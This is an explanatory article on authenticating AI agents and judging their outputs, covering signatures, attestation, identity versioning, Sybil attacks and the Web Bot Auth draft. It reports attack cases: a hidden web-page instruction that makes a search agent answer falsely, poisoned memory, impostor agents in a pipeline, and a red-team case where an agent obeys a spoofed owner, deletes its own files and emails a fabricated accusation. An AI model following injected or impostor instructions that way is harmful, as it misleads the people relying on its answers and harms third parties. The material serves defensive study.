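# Authenticating AI agents: verifying identity and reliability before using their outputs

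## What an identity check on an AI agent can and cannot answer

Authenticating an AI agent means checking that a message or request really comes from the agent it names. An AI agent is a language model with instructions and tools that carries out a task over several steps, such as searching a database, reading the results, deciding what to look up next and writing an answer. Organisations now join these agents into pipelines, in which one agent's output becomes another's input, and some of the agents may belong to outside companies. The recipient of a result, which may be a person, a program or another agent, has to decide whether it comes from the named sender and how far to believe it. An identity check helps directly with the first decision, but its bearing on the second is weaker and less obvious.

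Computer security specialists have worked for decades on proving identity, mostly for human users and conventional programs. The spread of agents has reopened the subject. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its in-house platform. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists open questions for public comment on each of four topics: how to identify agents, authenticate them, limit what they may do and audit them afterwards. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and the project is still soliciting comments.

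### A one-word answer from an outside vendor

Suppose a drug-safety team runs a pipeline for reviewing medical literature. Its orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks and collects results, queries an outside vendor's search agent to find out whether a certain drug trial reported liver damage. The reply has the header "from the vendor's search agent" and a one-word body, "no". Another agent will copy that word into a summary table that a physician will read.

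An identity check in the ordinary sense would catch a forged reply, but not the other reasons the "no" might be wrong. The orchestrator has only a string of characters, including the header, and anyone who can reach the pipeline's inbox could have typed it. Even if the reply is authentic, the vendor may have swapped in a cheaper model last week. The agent may have read the abstract and skipped the table of adverse events, or found a different trial of the same drug. It may also have done everything properly with a report that omits the liver findings.

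The example is also harder than the cases official work has covered so far. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's first effort to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and a better view of them, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The vendor's agent is similar to those external agents because the team, despite having a contract with the vendor, cannot inspect the vendor's machines.

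### Seven questions about one message

The receiver's doubt about the "no" breaks up into several questions, and different kinds of evidence answer them.

| What the receiver may ask | What can answer it | A good answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the sender? | Authentication of the operator | The vendor, with which the team has a contract |
| On whose behalf does the agent act, and what may it do? | Proof of delegation, then authorization | It works for the drug-safety team and may search the team's paid databases |
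| Which model and instructions produced the text? | Attestation | The version of the search agent that the vendor advertised |
| Did anyone alter the text on the way? | A digital signature | The vendor's system sent "no" and "no" arrived |
| Is this the agent the team dealt with before? | Authentication for the name, attestation for the configuration | Same key as last month, same model and instructions |
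| How often is it right on such questions? | Reliability testing | A known error rate on trials with known liver findings |
| Is this answer right? | Checking the output | Somebody opens the trial report and looks |

Authentication is checking that a claimed identity is the true one, and authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes authentication as supplying the "who" that an authorization decision needs. When an agent acts on behalf of a user, the system must authenticate both the agent software and the user, and must also capture the user's intention to grant certain permissions. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and delegation is the principal's grant of part of its authority to the agent. In the example, the drug-safety team is the principal,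 and it lets the vendor's agent search a journal database that the team pays for. That grant matters a good deal to the database's owner, but it has no bearing on whether the "no" is true.

Much of the work on agent identity addresses the problem a database owner faces when an agent requests something valuable. The service must decide whether this agent may perform this action for this principal at this moment, which South calls the central question for any service. An orchestrator, by contrast, has already received the message it requested and must decide how much to rely on it. Access-control methods only partly apply to that decision.

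Attestation is evidence about which software, model or configuration is running, signed by something other than the agent itself. The signer must be separate because an orchestrator that asks a search agent which model it runs on has no more reason to trust that answer than the agent's other outputs. An agent's credentials (the keys, certificates or tokens it presents to prove a claim about itself) are not enough either. The industry schemes that *VET Your Agent* (2025) reviews all assume that whoever controls the host machine is honest, and none of them ties the configuration an agent declares to the run that produced its output. A vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate for its premium search agent and answer with the budget one.

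Whether an agent is the same one as last time therefore depends on what is being compared, since a vendor can change the model while the key stays the same. The key is enough for a team that wants to know whom to complain to, but a team that relies on last month's good results also needs to know whether the agent has changed. Hsu and colleagues list model updates, new tools and expanded credentials among the changes that can invalidate a claim about an agent's reliability.

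Reliability is how often an agent's outputs are correct on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Hsu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for assurance that an agent will stay within intended bounds, but their conclusion that "identity cannot speak to reliability" holds for both meanings. An identity check cannot supply a track record, but it can help show which agent a record belongs to. Suppose the vendor publishes a test in which its agent missed liver findings in 3 of 200 trials. That record helps the orchestrator only if the agent now answering is the one that was tested, and establishing this requires both identity and attestation. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose that an agent's credential refer to its assurance record, so that the other party can confirm that the record describes the agent it is dealing with.

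When an output is easy to check directly, the receiver can decide whether to believe it without most of the other evidence. If the agent had answered "yes, in the table on page 14", the orchestrator could have opened page 14. A "no" is harder to confirm because somebody has to read the whole report, which is the work the team was paying the vendor to do. The receiver therefore relies most on the sender's record, and so on knowing who the sender is, when the answer is negative.

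### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Proof of who sent a message rests mostly on key pairs. A program generates a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a linked public key, which the owner gives to anyone who wants it. Computing the public key from the private key takes an instant, but existing computers cannot do the reverse in a practical amount of time.

The owner of a key pair can make digital signatures. Write *m* for the message, *sk* for the private (secret) key and *pk* for the public key. The sender computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends *m* and *s* together. The receiver computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which comes out as valid or invalid. In a sound scheme nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce a value that passes the check for a new message, and a signature made for one message fails when someone attaches it to another. If somebody on the route changes the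 vendor's "no" to "yes", or so much as adds a full stop, verification fails. (A signature does not hide the message. That takes encryption, which is a separate operation.)

How much the orchestrator learns from a valid signature depends on what the vendor signed. A signature on the word "no" alone would fit any yes-or-no question put to the agent, so the signed text should also contain the question, the trial's registration number and the time. The language model usually has no part in the signing. Ordinary software around the model holds the private key and signs whatever text the model produces, so even a careless answer gets a valid signature.

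A public key is only a number, so the orchestrator needs evidence that it belongs to the vendor. A certificate provides that evidence. It is a short document containing a name, a public key and an expiry date, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks the applicant's right to the name, such as control of a web domain. The orchestrator already holds the authority's public key, typically because it came with the operating system. It uses that key to verify the certificate, then uses the vendor's key from the certificate to verify the message. The orchestrator must still trust the authority to check carefully and the vendor to keep its private key secret. If the private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. The authority does not check whether the applicant's agents read adverse-event tables properly.

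Many systems use tokens instead of requiring a signature on every message. A token is a string that a server issues to a client after checking it, and the client presents the token with later requests. Suppose the vendor's agent posts its answers to the team's inbox using a token the team issued. If this is a bearer token, anyone who holds it can use it. The same is true of API keys, the fixed strings that services give their customers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, states that neither API keys nor bearer tokens prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that carries them from tool to tool adds to the places where they can leak. With a bearer token, then, the team learns only that the "no" came from somebody who had the token.

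A key-bound token closes most of this gap. The server ties the token to the client's public key when it issues it, and the client must send a new signature, made with the matching private key, each time it uses the token. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one such design, in which the signature covers the details of the request, including the time and a number used only once. A thief who copies only the token cannot sign a new request, and an old signature does not match a new request. NIST claims only that such binding can mitigate "many" cases of token theft, and this caution is right because a thief who also takes the private key can still use the token.

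An identity check can't tell agents apart if they share a credential. If the vendor runs its search agent, its translation agent and its billing agent on the same key, a valid signature identifies the vendor but not which of the three agents wrote the "no". Sharing appears to be common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

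### How agents differ from people and ordinary programs

A human login checks something the person is (a fingerprint), has (a phone) or knows (a password), and relies on that person having a single body that persists from day to day and that nobody can duplicate. An agent has no equivalent, because anyone with access to its files can copy its model, instructions and keys. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the copies are then cryptographically indistinguishable. The search agent that answered on Monday and the one that answers on Tuesday may be different instances. Xu and Liu (2026) add in *AgentDID* that operators create agents on demand and that agents move between platforms, so their identities are short-lived and closely tied to the state of a particular run. The name on a credential may therefore refer to a model, a configuration, a running process or a grant of authority.

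Many agents also keep no memory between tasks. Without stored records, such an agent cannot offer the rough proof of identity that a person on the telephone can give by recalling last week's conversation. Any continuity it has comes from its keys and the files its operator keeps.

An agent's behaviour cannot replace these marks, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, and small differences in the surrounding text also affect the output. The orchestrator could ask the liver question twice and get "no" and then "yes" from the same agent with the same key.

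Sources disagree about how much of this is new. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity infrastructure for agents must be designed from first principles, and that relaxing or extending systems built for humans will not produce it. In its post, NIST describes many of the current problems as decades-old problems in identity management and favors building on existing standards. NIST's position is more convincing on copying and missing memory, since ordinary server programs also run in many identical copies and retain nothing between runs, and engineers have long given them credentials. Agents' variable output is harder to fit into existing standards. Conventional programs can also misbehave, but their operators can usually test a fixed version and expect it to treat the same input the same way tomorrow.

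AI agents differ most from conventional programs in how they handle the text they read. A conventional program follows the instructions in its code and treats a document as data. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate them. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose a web page about the trial contains a line, invisible to human visitors, telling AI systems to report that there were no liver findings. The vendor's search agent opens the page, follows the line and answers "no". The vendor's software signs this false answer, and every identity check passes because the certificate and signature are valid and the model is the advertised one. Biometric Update describes prompt injection as a way to trick an agent into expanding its own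 reach, which is one serious use of it. But this agent only searched, read and replied, all of which it was entitled to do, so an authorization check would have let the answer through as well.

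## What counts as the same agent

"The vendor's search agent" could refer to any of four things. Otsuka and colleagues separate them because people who confuse them end up with credentials that identify the wrong one. Two of the usual credentials are hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing one character of the file produces an unrelated string. Nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash, so matching hashes show that the files are identical.

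| What the name may refer to | What it consists of | Usual credential | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | An architecture and its weights, the numbers that training produced | A model card or a hash of the weights | Until the developer retrains it |
| The configured agent | The instructions, persona and tools around a model | An agent card or a hash of the instructions | A session or a task |
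| The running process | One execution of the software on one machine | A short-lived certificate or token, for example under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs | Brief, since a restart brings a new process |
| The delegated authority | What a person or organisation allows the agent to do | An OAuth token, the kind an app receives when a user clicks "allow" | As long as the grant |

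These credentials differ in what they prove. A model card is the developer's description of a model's training data, intended uses and test results, and it doesn't show that the vendor is running that model. An agent card is likewise an operator's description of its own agent. A process certificate is better evidence, but it shows only that a particular program is running. Delegated authority differs from the rest because it has to be granted to something, which can be a model, a configured agent or a process.

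### Five hard cases

Ordinary business decisions can change one of the four and leave the others alone.

| Case | Model | Configured agent | Running process | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model overnight and keeps the key | New | Same instructions and tools | New | Same |
| A thousand copies run under one credential | Same | Same | A thousand | One grant, shared |
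| The vendor changes one sentence of the instructions | Same | New | New | Same |
| Poisoned memory carries over from an earlier session | Same | Same instructions, altered memory | New | Same |
| Two vendors resell one model | Same | Different | Different | Different |

Zhao and Zhao (2026) argue in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that an agent remains the same agent when a vendor replaces its model. They define the lasting agent as an identity record, a private memory and a versioned software "body" of code, prompts and tools, and they treat the model and the host machine as replaceable. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity record, memory and task history. They note that this does not establish that the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

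Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured how an agent's behaviour changes when its underlying model is replaced. They gave three freely downloadable models the same persona and the same memory of three past decisions, then ran each through 96 multiple-choice workplace scenarios in 12 regulated fields, challenging the agent after its first answer. When challenged, Gemma chose a rule-abiding option in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Restarting the same model changed its figure by less than a percentage point. Swapping Gemma for GLM changed the figure by 3.3 points, and swapping it for DeepSeek changed it by 2.5, both more than restarts would explain. Swapping between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference. Every model stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking the agents would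 not have revealed these differences.

The differences are small, and the 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference (0.1 to 5.3) barely excludes zero. The test also measured obedience to rules, which may have little to do with reading adverse-event tables. Still, the results show that running the same files on a new model need not produce the same agent. A team that wants an unfinished task resumed can accept Zhao and Zhao's answer, but one that relies on last month's error rate should treat the agent as new until someone has tested it.

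A thousand copies of an agent share a model and instructions, so a test of one is evidence about the reliability of all of them. Controlling them is harder. To stop one copy that has followed a planted instruction, the vendor has to revoke the shared credential, which stops all thousand. The copies also share a name, so it can't be used to determine which one should carry on with a task. Zhao and Zhao's software therefore gives one copy at a time the right to continue, using a counter that goes up each time that right moves, and rejects requests that carry an old number. This works among copies that follow the protocol, but a malicious copy with working credentials can ignore it.

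The one-sentence edit might read "use British spelling" or "if the report is unclear, answer no". Either edit gives the instructions a completely new hash, but only the second should worry the physician. Nor can a reader always predict an edit's effect from its text. When Kang and colleagues compared runs with and without the persona and memory, the added text raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no detectable effect on the other two models.

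An agent with poisoned memory can match the usual hashes and still give a wrong answer. Suppose that in March the search agent read a planted page and saved a note that the manufacturer had retracted its liver findings. In April, a new session with the same model, instructions and key loads the note and answers "no". Zhao and Zhao count a growing memory as continuous as long as each version extends the last recorded one, but a false note meets that condition as easily as a true one. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) states a stricter rule for an agent's declared identity, under which an authorised update may create a new version but an untrusted request must not. That rule is harder to apply to memory because the agent saves its own notes by a route the vendor has authorised, and somebody would have to judge what the notes say.

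Conversely, resale can make one model look like two independent agents. The team asks two vendors about the trial and is reassured to get two "no"s signed with different keys. But if both vendors run the same model, it may have missed the same table twice, and the team can't tell that from the keys.

### Fixing identity by key or by hash

A receiver that files results under an agent's name has to decide what to tie that name to as the agent changes. The main candidates are the vendor's key and a hash of the agent's configuration.

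The argument for identifying an agent by its vendor's private key starts from the receiver's need for a name that stays the same through routine updates, because the receiver keeps contracts, complaints and past results under that name. Only the vendor can sign with the key, and it can keep using the same key however much it changes the agent. By this argument, the receiver should treat whatever signs with the key as the same agent.

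An agent clearly needs a lasting name, since operators routinely swap models to cut costs or because a developer has withdrawn the old one. The claim that only the vendor can sign is less certain, because a vendor can lend or sell its key. Some systems also make an agent's identity easy to sell. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a protocol for registering AI agents on public blockchains that represents each agent's identity as a token the owner can transfer. Clients' ratings attach to the token's number, so a buyer would get the ratings along with the name.

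The more serious problem is that past results stay with the key even after the system that earned them is replaced. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds a high reputation and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) raises a similar objection to EigenTrust and PowerTrust, older methods that combine participants' ratings of one another into overall scores. These methods assume fairly stable participants and do not directly address replaced code. The record still seems to be evidence of the vendor's care, since a company whose last six releases were accurate probably tests the seventh, but it is only indirect evidence of how often the new model misses liver findings.

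The argument for identifying an agent by a hash of its model, instructions and tools is that these three determine how often it is right. The hash changes whenever any of them does, so two answers under the same hash come from the same system, and a track record under that hash belongs to that system.

The list of causes is too short, as the March note shows. The agent's memory and the search index it consults also affect its answers. The vendor could include memory in the hash, but then the hash would change after nearly every session.

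Sensitivity is a problem even without memory, because each edit resets the record. Say the team checks 20 of the agent's answers a week, all on trials with known liver findings, and the vendor edits the instructions every Monday. No version has more than 20 checked answers. An agent that misses one finding in ten would get through 20 without a miss about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a week without a miss would be weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Resetting also lets a careless vendor erase a bad record by adding a space to the instructions.

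A hash of an agent's configuration does not by itself show that the configuration produced the answer. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to write a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues object that this hash is a static entry that an outside issuer vouches for. An attacker who compromises the issuer can get a swapped model approved.

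Versioned identities are the obvious compromise. The vendor keeps one long-lived name, secured by its key, and uses it to publish a signed list of versions, each with its own hash and a link to the previous version. *VET Your Agent* proposes a format for declaring a configuration, the Agent Identity Document. The orchestrator can then see that today's "no" came from version 14 and that the test on 200 trials used version 12. How much of version 12's record to carry over is a statistical question, but the team knows to ask it, and a vendor can't escape a bad record by adding a space to change the hash.

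Zhao and Zhao keep separate version histories for the identity record, memory and body, but not for the model, so the overnight replacement would not produce a new version. The drug-safety team would want the model versioned too, but would depend on the vendor to declare each change. Ramil and colleagues hope to catch undeclared swaps by comparing an agent's behaviour with its registered profile. Kang and colleagues' figures suggest that this could take a lot of checking, since about 480 runs per model in each condition were barely enough to tell Gemma from DeepSeek. Models may differ more on other tasks.

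### An ID for each session

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attach the identifier to an *instance*, which is roughly one user's chat session with a system. They do this because two sessions with the same system can behave differently if the users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. A complaint about the hijacked session should lead an investigator to that session. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of one plane.

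The ID has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, and the system part should change if the underlying model does. Chan and colleagues therefore give the opposite answer to Zhao and Zhao about the overnight replacement. The ID also contains or links to information about the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest including a system card (a model card for the whole system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that this one descends from or has created.

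These links resolve many of the hard cases. When a user reloads a saved session, it keeps its ID and any incidents on its record. If a user regenerates an answer and continues both conversations, each branch gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data, calls for a new system identifier with a link to the old one. A company that builds its product on another company's system should pass on the original system's ID. With that ID, the team would have known that its two "no"s had a common source. Chan and colleagues admit that the scheme has gaps. For example, a user can avoid a link to a session with a bad record by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

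Before relying on an ID, a receiver needs to know that it arrived unaltered, that its claimed author wrote it and that it belongs to the instance in question. Signatures and similar tools can help with all three. The receiver must also trust the author, an issue Chan and colleagues leave aside. Even an honest author's information can be out of date. They note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. They also worry that IDs could expose users' activities, and they recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people.

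For the liver question, a session ID helps most after something has gone wrong. A session that answers one question has no track record, so the orchestrator would have to use the system half of the identifier to find evidence of reliability. Several later proposals attach identity to something longer-lived. Zhao and Zhao treat a chat session as one replaceable connection to the agent. *AICID* (2026) proposes a persistent identifier for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, with a public record of the base model, its version and the human operator. Xu, Liu and colleagues keep a stable identifier but have the receiver challenge the agent before each interaction for evidence of its current context and workload, which an old credential can't provide.

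### One operator behind many agents

In the overnight replacement, one name covers two systems. A single party can also pose as many independent ones, which is called a Sybil attack. If the team puts the liver question to five agents from an open marketplace and goes with the majority, an operator that secretly runs three of them decides the result.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to prevent one party from posing as many among strangers. Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from the identities they present. A hash of a public key gives an entity an identity that nobody else can forge, but the entity can generate as many key pairs as it likes, and every signature it makes with them is valid. Without an authority to consult, the only direct evidence that two identities belong to two entities is that together they do something one entity could not. For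 instance, a receiver might give each identity a limited time to find an input whose hash ends in *n* zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single step.

Douceur proved four limits on tests of this kind:

- An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as *ρ* participants.
- If the receiver does not test all identities at the same moment, one attacker can present any number of them, solving the puzzles one after another.
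- If the receiver accepts any identity for which *q* accepted identities vouch, then *q* colluding entities can vouch for any number of fakes.
- If the honest participants test at different times and accept vouching, even the weakest attacker can obtain |*C*|/*q* identities, rounded down, where |*C*| is the number of honest participants. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, that makes 100.

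He concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, unless all participants have nearly equal resources and test one another simultaneously, which is impossible in a large network. The result concerns parties who start as strangers, so it applies fully to the open marketplace but not to the team's dealings with a vendor it has under contract.

The attack is easier than it was in 2002 because agents are easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent-scale attack requires only computing power, whereas human collusion requires willing participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Anyone counting agents on Moltbook would badly overestimate the number of independent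 opinions, although running 90 agents, roughly the average per identified principal, is not in itself an attack.

The ERC-8004 registries are stronger evidence because fake identities appear to be distorting their ratings. The protocol forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Xiong and colleagues examined the records on three blockchains up to May 2026 and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated Sybil activity. Removing the flagged reviews left 16% of rated agents on Ethereum with no valid feedback, and 78% and 87% on the other two. The flags are inferred from patterns of behaviour, so some may be wrong. The cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation is easier to establish, with a median of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the others.

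The simplest way to make identities more expensive is to charge a fee for them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect by basing a provider's rating on payments that connect it to businesses the buyer already trusts, so faking a rating requires spending money. The study used data on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard recommendation method. But the payments averaged about nine cents, so that cost may be small compared with what someone could gain from a wrong answer about a drug. When identities carry a fee, the number an attacker can create depends on their money, much as it depends on their computing power with Douceur's puzzles.

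The other remedy is an authority that vouches for each identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification, as Douceur had, or offered no solution. The authority has to check that each applicant is a separate party. An ordinary web certificate does not show this, because one company can own many domains. Douceur also warned about systems that rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, one storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature that let machines vary their addresses would have undermined this method.

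Tying each agent to a person or company lets a receiver count principals instead of agents. The team would then see that three of its five marketplace agents share an owner and count their answers as one, unless the owner had registered a separate company for each agent. The link reduces privacy, and Otsuka and colleagues list a less demanding method, one that does not require proof of a unique human, as an open problem.

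## Proving who sent a message and on whose behalf

Many pipelines don't require agents to present a credential. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) that current frameworks for connecting agents identify each one by its position in the workflow. The orchestrator sends a task to the search agent's slot and treats whatever comes back from that slot as the search agent's answer. If the call fails and the orchestrator tries again, nothing confirms that the same program answers the second time. In the drug-safety pipeline, an intruder who answered in the vendor's slot during a retry could supply the "no" without forging a signature, because the orchestrator doesn't require one.

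### Impostors in a ten-agent pipeline

To see whether ordinary systems leave this opening, Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded agent runs on two public benchmarks, GAIA (general research questions) and SWE-bench Lite (software bugs), in which human annotators had already marked 836 errors. They found failures of a kind that an impostor could exploit in 77 runs, and in 45 runs agents repeated a failed tool call without checking that the retry reached the same endpoint. Nobody had attacked these systems, so the records show unguarded retries but no impostors. The exploitable failures were far more common in the software runs (83.9%) than in the research runs (44.0%), although the software runs used only one agent. Much of this evidence therefore concerns tools that could have changed between calls rather than one agent posing as another.

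Bappy and colleagues tested impersonation more directly in a pipeline of ten agents. An orchestrator and a planner divided up each task, two researchers, an analyst and a coder worked on it in parallel, a reviewer and a critic checked the results, and a summarizer and a validator produced the final answer. Bappy's team ran the pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 under four kinds of attack, for 1,080 attack runs in all. In the substitution attack, they replaced up to two of the parallel agents with impostors and counted a success when later agents accepted the false content and passed it on. The impostors succeeded in 76% to 78% of runs, depending on the model. The reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content, so accuracy fell less than under the other attacks. But even with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recovered most often, the pipeline got back to a correct result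 in only 22% of cases.

The paper ranks prompt injection as the most effective of the four attacks, with a success rate of 61% to 72%, but reports higher rates for the other three: substitution, a single corrupted agent whose result the orchestrator accepts unchecked (79% to 83%), and a false signal that makes the pipeline skip its remaining steps (81% to 86%). The ranking may reflect accuracy instead, since prompt injection reduced it the most. The number of runs is also inconsistent, because four attacks, three models, three versions of each attack and the stated 20 tasks make 720 runs, while 30 tasks would make 1,080. These inconsistencies cast doubt on the exact percentages, but impostors would still be a problem unless the rates were badly wrong.

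Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the structure of the pipeline and that a better model would barely help. This is plausible for substitution, since the three models' success rates are within two points of one another and a model that receives no credential has nothing to check. But the experiment varied only the model, so it can't show how much a credential check would have reduced the damage. Their formal argument adds little, because its formula for the chance of success has no term for the model, even though models produce the messages that the formula describes.

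### A display name accepted as proof

A reliable identifier doesn't help an agent unless the agent also knows whose it is. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent's owner was the person who had configured it. One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris.

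The researcher then changed their own display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it noticed that the account's Discord user ID, which stays fixed when the display name changes, was still the researcher's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the name. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, took a new name and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its whole contact list a fabricated accusation against a named person.

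This was one successful attack on one agent, and Shapira and colleagues mention that several researchers had tried the impersonation and failed before somebody found the gap. The case therefore shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The false Chris had the same user ID in both channels. In the first, Ash could compare that ID with what had gone before. In the second, Ash lacked both a record of which ID belonged to the real Chris and a rule requiring it to check.

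Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions, but note that this would work only on Discord. Even there, the language model would have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, and a persuasive message might cause it to skip that check. Ordinary software can compare the IDs before the model sees the message. Software normally checks signatures this way too, so the orchestrator can reject a forged "no" without using a language model.

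### Signing a web request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a common way for bots to sign their web requests. The method and the working group developing it are both called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why the usual ways of identifying bots are not enough. Any program can copy a bot's User-Agent, the text label it sends to identify itself to a website. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but a bot on a rented cloud machine uses the cloud company's addresses. The current version of the paper is a working draft issued on 1 September 2026, so its details may change.

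Suppose the vendor's search agent sends its answer to the drug-safety team's inbox as a web request whose body is "no". Under the draft, the steps are as follows.

1. **The vendor publishes a key.** It generates a key pair and lists the public key in a key directory, a file at a reserved location on its web domain.
2. **The agent's software chooses what to sign.** The signature must cover the destination (at least the name of the inbox's server) and the address of the key directory. It must also cover the time of signing, an expiry time, a key identifier and a tag that marks the method. The key identifier is a hash of the public key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time no more than 24 hours ahead.
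3. **The software signs.** It writes the covered items out in a fixed format as a single text, *b*, and computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *b*). It then adds three headers to the request, which contain the signature, the list of covered items and the address of the key directory.
4. **The inbox's server finds the key.** It fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks the key whose hash matches the identifier. It can keep a copy for later requests.
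5. **The server verifies.** It rebuilds *b* from the request as it arrived, computes Verify(*pk*, *b*, *s*) and checks the expiry time.

The result can be "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". A request is unverified if the server could not get the key, for example because the vendor's website was down. Meunier and Major advise receivers not to treat this as a failed check, since a broken website is no evidence against the sender. For the same reason, a receiver must not erase its stored copy of a key when a fetch fails. Otherwise, a short outage at the vendor would make every receiver stop recognising the key.

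The server also has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stores keys by identifier alone, an attacker can send it a harmless request that names the attacker's own directory, and the server will store the attacker's key. The attacker can then send a forged "no" that names the vendor's directory but gives the identifier of the attacker's key. The server finds that key, verifies the signature and attributes the forgery to the vendor. The vendor can't discover this or stop it by changing its keys, because the server never fetches the vendor's directory.

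In this scheme the directory's address is the lasting name, so the team can still recognise the vendor after it replaces its keys. This improves on using the key itself as the name, but a domain can change hands too. A valid signature proves that somebody with a private key matching one in that directory signed the covered items. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is benign. An operator can also abandon an address and set up another at any time, so the method offers no protection against Sybil attacks. Meunier and Major designed it so that honest bots could identify themselves to websites.

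### What the signature can leave out

The required items do not include the body of the request, which contains the "no". Anything the sender leaves out of *b* can change without affecting the check in step 5. To protect the body, the sender has to add a header containing a hash of it, called the content digest, and sign that header too. The receiver then also has to hash the body it received and compare the result with the digest.

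The sender can narrow the signature in other ways too.

| What the signature covers, besides the required items | What somebody who copies the request can do before it expires |
|---|---|
| The name of the server only | Attach the signature to any request to that server, with any content |
| The full address and the type of request | Send different content to the same address |
| The full address, the type of request and the content digest | Send the same content again |
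| All of these and a one-time number that the receiver records | Nothing that this receiver will accept, if the original arrived first |

With only the minimum in the first row, someone who copied the signature from the vendor's "no" could use it for the rest of the day to send the team a "yes" or answers about other drugs. Encryption keeps outsiders from copying requests in transit, but a company often puts another server in front of its own to filter traffic, and that server receives the signature first. Signatures may also end up in logs.

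Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most bots only fetch pages, and those requests usually have no body. Requiring a digest would also make every agent hold in memory data that it could otherwise send piece by piece. Leaving it optional is sensible for a website deciding whether to let a bot in, but a team receiving medical findings should refuse any answer whose signature omits the digest.

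The Web Bot Auth draft covers requests, so if the orchestrator asks the question in a web request and the "no" comes back as the response, the vendor's answer is unsigned. The encrypted connection still shows the orchestrator that it is talking to the vendor's domain, but leaves no proof that the team could show anyone else if the vendor later denied answering "no". The general standard for web signatures, on which the draft builds, does allow signed responses, and the draft itself uses one to sign the key directory's contents with the directory's own keys.

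A stolen key is harder to deal with than a copied signature. The draft includes no way to revoke a key, so the vendor can only delete it from the directory and wait for receivers to refresh their copies, which can take a day with the setting in the draft's example. Meunier and Major name short expiry times as the only faster remedy. These limit how long a copied signature can be used, but a thief with the private key can keep making new ones.

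### Credentials for running programs

Web Bot Auth identifies the vendor to outside parties. Inside the vendor's data centre, the search agent also has to identify itself to other programs, such as the one that keeps the private key and signs outgoing answers. If that program signed answers from any other program, the signature on the "no" would prove very little. SPIFFE, the open standard for identifying running programs, addresses this problem.

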